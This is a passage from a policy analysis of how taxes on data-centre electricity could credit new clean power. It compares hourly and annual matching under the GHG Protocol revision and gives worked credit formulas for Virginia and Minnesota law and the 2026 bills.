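Few new hydrogen plants will use the rules, because in July 2025 Congress limited the credit to plants that begin construction before 2028. The tests are still a useful model for other laws.

### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's revision

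The Greenhouse Gas Protocol writes the standards that most companies follow when they report emissions. Its rules for purchased electricity, known as Scope 2, date from 2015 and require two figures. The *location-based* figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The *market-based* figure is based on the company's contracts and certificates. On a grid that averages 0.4 tonnes per MWh, a steady 100 MW data centre would have location-based emissions of about 350,000 tonnes a year, but its market-based figure could be zero if the company bought enough certificates.

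The current rules let organisations match certificates to their consumption annually and across broad markets, and do not require new plants. In October 2025 the GHG Protocol proposed stricter rules, described in its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Large organisations would have to match certificates to consumption by the hour, using power that could plausibly be delivered to them. Smaller organisations could continue with annual matching, and a legacy clause would protect some existing contracts. For unmatched electricity, organisations would use an emissions rate that excludes clean power claimed by others, or a fossil-fuel rate if no such figure exists.

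The proposal did not directly test whether supply was new, but it did limit claims on *standard supply*, the power that a utility's customers already pay for through their ordinary rates. If hydropower made up 30% of that supply, a company could claim it for 30% of its consumption but could not buy the right to claim more. The limit would cover many old hydroelectric and nuclear plants, but not those that sell on the open market. A data centre could still sign a contract with one of those and report zero emissions.

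The table applies each set of rules to the steady load of 2,400 MWh a day, as if the hydrogen tests covered data centres.

| Supply | Hydrogen credit | Protocol's current rules | Protocol's 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New local solar farm | 2,400 MWh until 2030, then 800 MWh | 2,400 MWh | 800 MWh |
| Existing local reactor | Usually none | 2,400 MWh | 2,400 MWh, unless it is standard supply |
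| Restarted local reactor | 2,400 MWh if it meets the conditions | 2,400 MWh | 2,400 MWh, unless it is standard supply |
| New wind farm in an unconnected region of the same country | None | Full annual output, up to the load | None |

The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and support for hourly matching was low. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that 22% of respondents strongly favoured it, but only 12% of businesses did. Opponents feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy, complained about the work of collecting and auditing hourly data, or wanted hourly matching to be optional. Companies and consultants supplied 62% of the responses, so the totals are better evidence of how those who would have to follow the rule felt about it than of whether it would cut emissions.

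In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board considered a compromise between two views, which GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) summarises. The "Three Pillars" view is that rules must cover time, place and newness for purchases to finance new clean power where it is needed. The "Market Expansion" view is that simple annual rules attract more buyers and therefore more money. In an informal poll, a supermajority of the board supported developing two market-based figures with different requirements, each allowing different claims. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both.

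Publishing two figures would help if readers could tell them apart, because a company could no longer present a large volume of cheap certificates as round-the-clock clean supply. If both figures were optional, companies would publish the more flattering one.

None of this is final, and the 2015 rules apply until the new standard is published. GHG Protocol (2026) plans to merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization, consult on a joint draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish it in the last quarter of 2028. For companies that want to start early, it recommends reporting physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without subtracting one from another.

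Hourly data may become public sooner through the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate goals. The initiative has made hourly matching optional for now, but Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour.

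### Where the technology companies stand

Google and Microsoft have announced plans to match their electricity use with clean power by the hour. Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors have favoured counting avoided emissions, through a group called the Emissions First Partnership. *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech's bid to rewrite the rules* (The Irish Times, 2024) reported that Amazon, Meta and Google had all funded and lobbied the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and paid for research that helped support their positions. Critics feared that the plan backed by Amazon and Meta would let companies report figures with little relation to their real pollution.

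The studies disclose their funding. A Google grant helped pay for the Princeton research that favours hourly matching, although the researchers kept editorial control, and Meta sponsored E3's study. Results that hold up in models with other funders, such as the advantage of hourly over annual matching, therefore deserve more weight, though the funding does not make either study wrong.

The choice of method greatly affects what a company can claim. Since 2017, Google has bought enough renewable energy each year to match its total electricity use, but *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) gives its hourly score for 2024 as 66%. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) reports that Google has since been expanding its use of certificates that record the hour of generation. Even the hourly score does not measure new power, because Google's method also counts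 clean electricity that was already in the local grid's supply. A data centre in a region with many old hydroelectric dams can therefore score well before Google signs any contracts there.

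## How should new clean power be credited?

A data centre that runs on a new wind farm uses as much electricity as an identical one that runs on gas. If electricity use is to measure the resources an operator commands, clean supply can lower what the operator owes but should not lower its recorded consumption.

### Two records

An authority that wants both to measure scale and to reward clean power has to keep two records. The *consumption record* lists the gross electricity each site uses in each hour, whatever the source. The *credit record* lists the clean generation each operator claims, with the plant, its opening date, the hour and the supporting certificate. Similarly, a charitable donation can reduce a person's income tax, but the tax return still shows their income before the deduction.

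If sites reported only their electricity use net of clean power, a reporting threshold could exclude the largest ones. A 1,000 MW campus with enough clean power would have a net consumption of zero, while a 50 MW site running on gas would show 438 GWh a year.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* observes that the burden of an electricity tax roughly scales with the size of an AI company. Any credit weakens that link, because two companies with equal consumption can then pay different amounts. It would also prevent outsiders from working out Virginia's total data-centre consumption from the tax revenue, so the state would have to publish that total separately.

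### The formula

With hourly matching, the operator owes

charge = rate × gross consumption − credit rate × sum over all hours of the lesser of load and eligible new clean generation

"Eligible" generation is generation that meets whatever tests the law sets for new supply and location. The credit for each hour is the lesser of eligible generation and the operator's electricity use, so an operator can't earn credit for more clean power than the electricity it used in that hour.

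The table applies the formula to one day at the steady 100 MW data centre with the new solar farm, which produces 300 MW for eight hours. The tax rate is Virginia's 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $11 per MWh, and the credit is an illustrative 0.55 cents, or $5.50 per MWh.

| | Hourly matching | Annual matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gross consumption | 2,400 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Tax before credit | $26,400 | $26,400 |
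| Clean power that earns credit | 800 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Credit | $4,400 | $13,200 |
| Amount owed | $22,000 | $13,200 |

Annual matching triples the credit for the same solar farm and data centre, from $1.6 million to $4.8 million a year. The consumption record shows 2,400 MWh a day in both cases. It would show the same if the operator contracted with an old reactor, a contract that would earn no credit.

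Annual matching is defensible because the solar farm's midday surplus still reaches the grid, but only the hourly formula gives an operator extra credit for covering night-time demand.

### On-site panels and batteries

Solar panels on the data centre's own land can earn the same credit as a distant solar farm, provided their output is counted in the site's recorded consumption. Suppose panels supply 20 MW of the site's 100 MW for eight hours, producing 160 MWh. The revenue meter shows imports of 2,240 MWh, but gross consumption is still 2,400 MWh, so the operator owes $26,400 less a credit of $880. If the authority taxed only the imports and also gave the credit, the panels would save the operator $2,640, three times the intended reward.

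Clean power stored in a battery should earn credit when it reaches the data centre. If it also earned credit on entering the battery, the operator would receive credit twice for the same electricity. If a battery charges partly from the grid, only the eligible share of its output should earn credit. For example, if three-quarters of the charge came from eligible solar, three-quarters of the discharge would qualify.

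Whether storage losses are taxed depends on where the battery is. Suppose a battery takes in the solar farm's 1,600 MWh surplus and returns 1,360 MWh at night. The matched total rises to 2,160 MWh and the credit to $11,880. If the farm and battery are on the data centre's site, the 240 MWh lost in the battery counts as site consumption. This brings gross consumption to 2,640 MWh, and the operator owes $17,160 after the credit. If the battery is at a distant solar farm, the loss happens before the electricity reaches the site, and the operator owes $14,520. Lawmakers could remove this difference by leaving storage losses untaxed while still including them in the consumption record.

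### Five ways to treat clean power

A partial credit is one of several designs. The table uses the same site and solar farm, without the battery.

| Design | Owed per day | What it rewards | Tax revenue | Measure of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | $26,400 | Using less electricity | Full | Revenue tracks consumption |
| Full exemption for matched power | $17,600 | New clean power, at 1.1 cents | Can fall to zero | Lost without a separate record |
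| Partial credit | $22,000 | New clean power, at 0.55 cents | At least half | Needs a separate record |
| Credit for capacity built | About $22,000, at $5,350 per MW a year | Building plants | Falls with each plant built | Needs a separate record |
| Separate carbon charge | $26,400, plus any carbon cost in the power price | Lower emissions from any cause | Full, plus carbon revenue | Revenue tracks consumption |

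With a full exemption, an operator that has matched its whole load with new clean power pays no tax on further growth if it matches that growth too. With a half-rate credit, it pays 0.55 cents on every kilowatt-hour, so using less still saves money.

A credit for capacity is easy to administer, because an inspector only has to confirm that the plant exists. But a 300 MW reactor would earn the same credit as a 300 MW solar farm while generating about three times as much electricity, and a plant that broke down would keep earning credit. A capacity credit suits batteries better, since they generate nothing and are valuable mainly because they are available when needed.

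A carbon charge is the most direct way to discourage emissions. At an illustrative $20 per tonne, a data centre running on simple-cycle turbines would pay about $11 per MWh for the carbon dioxide from its fuel, roughly doubling what it pays under Virginia's electricity tax, while one running on wind would pay nothing. The charge would have to cover small on-site engines as well as large power stations, or it would push operators towards the engines. Because the charge doesn't depend on a plant's age, nobody has to decide which plants are new, but a new wind farm gets no advantage over an old one. Virginia's policy is close to this design. *Governor Spanberger Signs Legislation to Address High Energy Costs & Rejoin RGGI* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026) announced the state's return to the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants, the day before the electricity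 tax began.

Under Virginia's $600 million cap, who pays for a credit would depend on how much electricity data centres use. Suppose credits covered 10 TWh of clean power and cost $55 million. If data centres used 50 TWh in total, the state's revenue would fall from $550 million to $495 million. If they used 70 TWh, the state would still keep $600 million and the $55 million would come out of the refunds, so operators without clean contracts would be paying for the credits of those with them.

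### Preventing double payment

Each megawatt-hour should have one certificate that records the hour of generation, in a registry the operator does not control. The operator retires the certificate when it claims the credit. Virginia's utilities already verify their certificates through PJM's tracking system. On-site panels need certificates too, or the operator could claim the credit and also sell the same clean power to another company.

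Certificates should expire quickly. Virginia lets utilities carry surplus certificates forward for five calendar years, which suits an annual target but would defeat hourly matching. For a tax credit, a certificate from noon on 3 June should cover only electricity used in that hour.

The rules need to set when a plant's eligibility starts and ends. Lawmakers could borrow the limit in the hydrogen rules and require a plant to have opened no more than 36 months before the data centre's load began. They could then end the credit after perhaps ten years of operation. Without an end date, a state could still be paying for a solar farm as new power when its panels were due for replacement.

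When several buyers share a plant, the contract should fix each one's percentage of every hour's output, and the percentages should never total more than 100. If the 300 MW farm generated only 180 MWh in a cloudy hour, buyers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would receive 90, 54 and 36 MWh. Without fixed shares, each buyer could claim the hours that suited it best, and the claims for that hour might total 250 MWh.

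The hardest overlap is with support the plant already receives. If a utility must buy a set amount of renewable power, generation that counts towards that target should earn no tax credit, because the law already required it. Subsidies are less clear, since many new plants need more than one source of money. A reasonable rule would exclude plants whose output a state has already paid for in full, and subtract from the credit any other payment for the same clean megawatt-hour. A plant that already received $3 per MWh could then earn the data centre a credit of only $2.50.

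### What Virginia and Minnesota already reward

Virginia taxes all data-centre electricity alike, but it rewards new clean power through utility bills. Utilities must meet rising renewable targets, and they recover the cost through charges on nearly all their customers. Large buyers that arrange their own clean supply can avoid some of these charges. A bill extending this arrangement to nuclear and other zero-carbon plants became law in March 2026 (Virginia Public Access Project, *HB369*, 2026).

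Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 369* (2026), in the version that a Senate committee proposed that February, sets out who qualifies:

- The buyer and its affiliates must have a combined load above 25 MW.
- A plant that supplies power along with its certificates must be in PJM's region and have opened after 1 January 2015.
- An older plant can qualify if investment in its thermal output has produced new electricity since 1 July 2026.
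- An older plant can also qualify if a contract signed after that date prevents a closure that the owner had already announced for financial reasons.

These tests are loose. A solar farm that opened in 2016 still passes a decade later. The clause on increased output appears to cover the whole plant, so a 30 MW improvement might qualify all the power from a 1,000 MW reactor. The test for plants at risk of closure is easy to check, but an owner could announce a closure to attract a buyer.

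In Virginia, the charges a buyer of clean power can avoid depend on what it contracts for. According to Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, a buyer that purchases only certificates can avoid only the cost of certificates, while one that buys power and certificates together can also avoid charges for new solar, onshore wind and storage. Both still pay the charge for offshore wind. Zero-carbon power from outside Virginia earns a smaller exemption than power from inside the state.

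In a worked example, Dominion Energy exempts a customer from ten-fourteenths of the charges. The state's renewable target for the utility was 14% in 2021, so the example seems to measure the customer's clean supply against that target rather than against the customer's total consumption. If so, a data centre that draws a steady 100 MW, or 876 GWh a year, could avoid the charges in 2026, when the target is 29%, with about 254 GWh of clean power.

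That would add little, because once a customer qualifies, its load drops out of the calculation of the utility's own target, which in this case would fall by the same 254 GWh. The law also reduces the amount the utility must procure by any new solar or wind capacity the customer contracts for, so the customer's contract would mostly replace the utility's. A data centre that matched all its consumption would add about 622 GWh beyond the target, at least on paper.

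The accounting is annual. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Accelerated Renewable Energy Buyers* tells customers to certify each year, either with the Commission or with their utility. Under the Virginia Administrative Code (2022), those certifying with the Commission file by 1 March for the year starting in June, using the previous calendar year's load. Using the previous year's load suits a factory better than a growing data centre. If a site averaged 50 MW last year and draws 100 MW now, a contract for a steady 50 MW would appear to cover all its electricity but would cover only half.

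Minnesota keeps its data-centre fee separate from its clean-power arrangement, so clean supply does not reduce the fee. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 12--H.F.No. 16*, which the governor signed in June 2025, charges large data centres annually according to forecast peak demand, from $2 million for 100 to 250 MW to $5 million for 750 MW or more. The fee does not rise in proportion to size, and at full load it comes to 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 100 MW site and 0.08 cents for a 750 MW one. The law also makes the fee data nonpublic, so outsiders cannot use the payments to compare sites.

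The same law requires each public utility to offer businesses an optional tariff for new clean energy or capacity. Customers pay the full cost of the new plant and receive an "energy and capacity credit". The utility cannot shift costs between these customers and its others. The law does not set the credit's size. For example, if a new plant cost $60 per MWh and saved the utility $45 per MWh on other power and capacity, a credit of $45 per MWh would leave the data centre paying a premium of $15 per MWh. An amendment from the Minnesota Senate (2026) repeats these terms and adds an exemption for some large data centres.

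### The 2026 proposals

Bloomberg Government's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026) counted at least 27 bills in 14 states that would end tax incentives for data centres or set stricter conditions for them, including on energy use. Virginia's House Bill 897, the most detailed attempt to require new clean supply, would have made that supply a condition of the sales-tax exemption for equipment.

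Under the test described in the Virginia Department of Taxation's *2026 Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), a data centre would have had to contract for clean power from July 2029 at the percentage its utility had to reach ten years later. In Dominion's territory, that would have meant 75% in 2029 and 100% by 2035. The plants would have had to be in Virginia or elsewhere in PJM's region, have started operating on or after 1 July 2020, and burn no fuel, even with carbon capture. From July 2027, data centres would also have had to stop using on-site fossil generation except for backup.

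The opening-date test was stricter than the one in House Bill 369, but the percentages applied to annual consumption. A 225 MW solar farm like the one in the example would have met the 75% requirement for a 100 MW data centre, while covering only a third of the data centre's consumption when measured hour by hour.

The bill offered a much larger reward than a tax credit could. The $1.94 billion equipment exemption, spread over the 54.5 TWh at which the electricity tax reaches its cap, is worth about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than six times the illustrative credit. Checking compliance would have cost the state an estimated $230,000 a year. But the reward was all or nothing, so an operator with 74% clean power could have lost the whole exemption. Under the credit formula, it would lose only the credit on the missing 1%.

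A Senate bill, SB 465, would have set a higher percentage. According to Prince William County's (2026) summary, an operator would have needed a PUE of 1.2 or less and, by January 2028, carbon-free renewable power equal to 90% of its electricity. The summary includes no rule about when the plants had to open, so power from old hydroelectric dams might have qualified. Another bill, HB 155, would have made approval of sites above 25 MW depend partly on storage, zero-carbon supply or other measures to offset their demand in peak hours.

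Virginia's House passed HB 897 in February and, according to DLA Piper (2026), put similar conditions in its version of the budget. Virginia Public Access Project's *HB897* (2026) lists the bill as killed. Inside Climate News' *After Months of Debate, Virginia Fails to Pass Data Center Clean Energy* reports that the final budget added no clean-energy requirements. Jay Ford of the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, a conservation group, said calling the result a success felt "a little bit like a shell game". The industry had warned that changing the exemption would endanger jobs and investment.

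### Would a credit get more plants built?

Supporters argue that data centres have the money and the long-term demand to finance plants that the grid needs. In Inside Climate News' *Virginia House Passes Data Center Tax Exemption, With Conditions*, Peter Anderson of the environmental group Appalachian Voices says that if data centres had to match new load with new clean energy, there would be "absolutely no need for Chesterfield", a 944 MW gas plant that Dominion plans to build for $1.47 billion. But Chesterfield is a peaker, which runs mainly when demand is highest. Solar power that matched data centres' annual consumption could leave the plant just as necessary on a winter morning before sunrise. Hourly matching, or a peak-hour test like the one in HB 155, comes closer to supporting his claim.

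A credit of 0.55 cents would also be a weak incentive. The solar farm would earn the data centre $4,400 a day on 2,400 MWh of output, or $1.83 per MWh generated, which is enough to change the decision only for projects that were already nearly profitable. An operator that matched 84% of its consumption hour by hour would earn $4.62 per MWh consumed. That is a little over half the extra cost of such matching in the Princeton model of California. In Wyoming and Colorado it is several times the extra cost, so much of the credit there would be a windfall.

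The main obstacle to construction may be permits or grid connections rather than money. In objecting to HB 897, the industry cited the difficulty of building renewable projects in Virginia. If local officials refuse permits or a project cannot get a grid connection, a credit will mostly reward plants that were going ahead anyway. Allowing plants anywhere in PJM's region to qualify reduces this problem but loosens the link between the plant and the data centre.

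Faster connection could be a stronger reward than cash. A 2026 Virginia act orders a study, due on 1 December, of whether large customers could finance storage, transmission upgrades and capacity increases at zero-carbon plants in return for earlier connection. At a dollar an hour each, the 59,500 H100s in a 100 MW data centre would bring in $1.4 million a day in rent before costs. Opening one day earlier would therefore bring in more revenue than ten months of the solar credit. A utility might connect the data centre before the promised plant was running, so the agreement would need a penalty for finishing the plant late.

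### Growth and the largest buyers

Critics object that credits make growth look harmless. A company that doubled both its data centres and its clean contracts would receive twice the credit, and the new plants would serve the added load instead of replacing existing gas generation. Ouzts reports in *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax* that Dominion expects data centres to account for more than half of its electricity sales by 2035. At that scale, their contracts could take many of the best sites and grid connections for clean power. In a comment in the Virginia House of Delegates record, the group Zero Carbon Virginia supported HB 897 but cited the state's finding that building enough infrastructure for unconstrained demand would be "very difficult".

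The partial credit addresses some of this, because the operator still pays at least half the tax on every kilowatt-hour and the consumption record shows the full growth. But the credit weakens the incentive to save electricity. In an hour when clean supply covers the whole load, using one kilowatt-hour less saves 0.55 cents in tax, compared with 1.1 cents without the credit.

Credits also favour companies that can sign long contracts. A bank will lend more readily against a 15-year contract with Google or Microsoft than against one with a small colocation company whose tenants may leave in three years. Virginia's 25 MW minimum excludes smaller customers. If a credit reduces revenue, the state has less to spend or has to collect more from everyone else, including data centres that could not get a clean power contract on similar terms.

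It would help if several small data centres could share one new plant, which Minnesota's law allows by letting a utility sign a clean-energy contract with "one or more customers". A utility could contract for 100 MW of wind and divide its hourly output among ten sites, and each site would claim the credit on its share. Lawmakers could also cap the credit per company, counting affiliates together as Virginia does for its 25 MW test, to keep the largest buyers from using up the budget.
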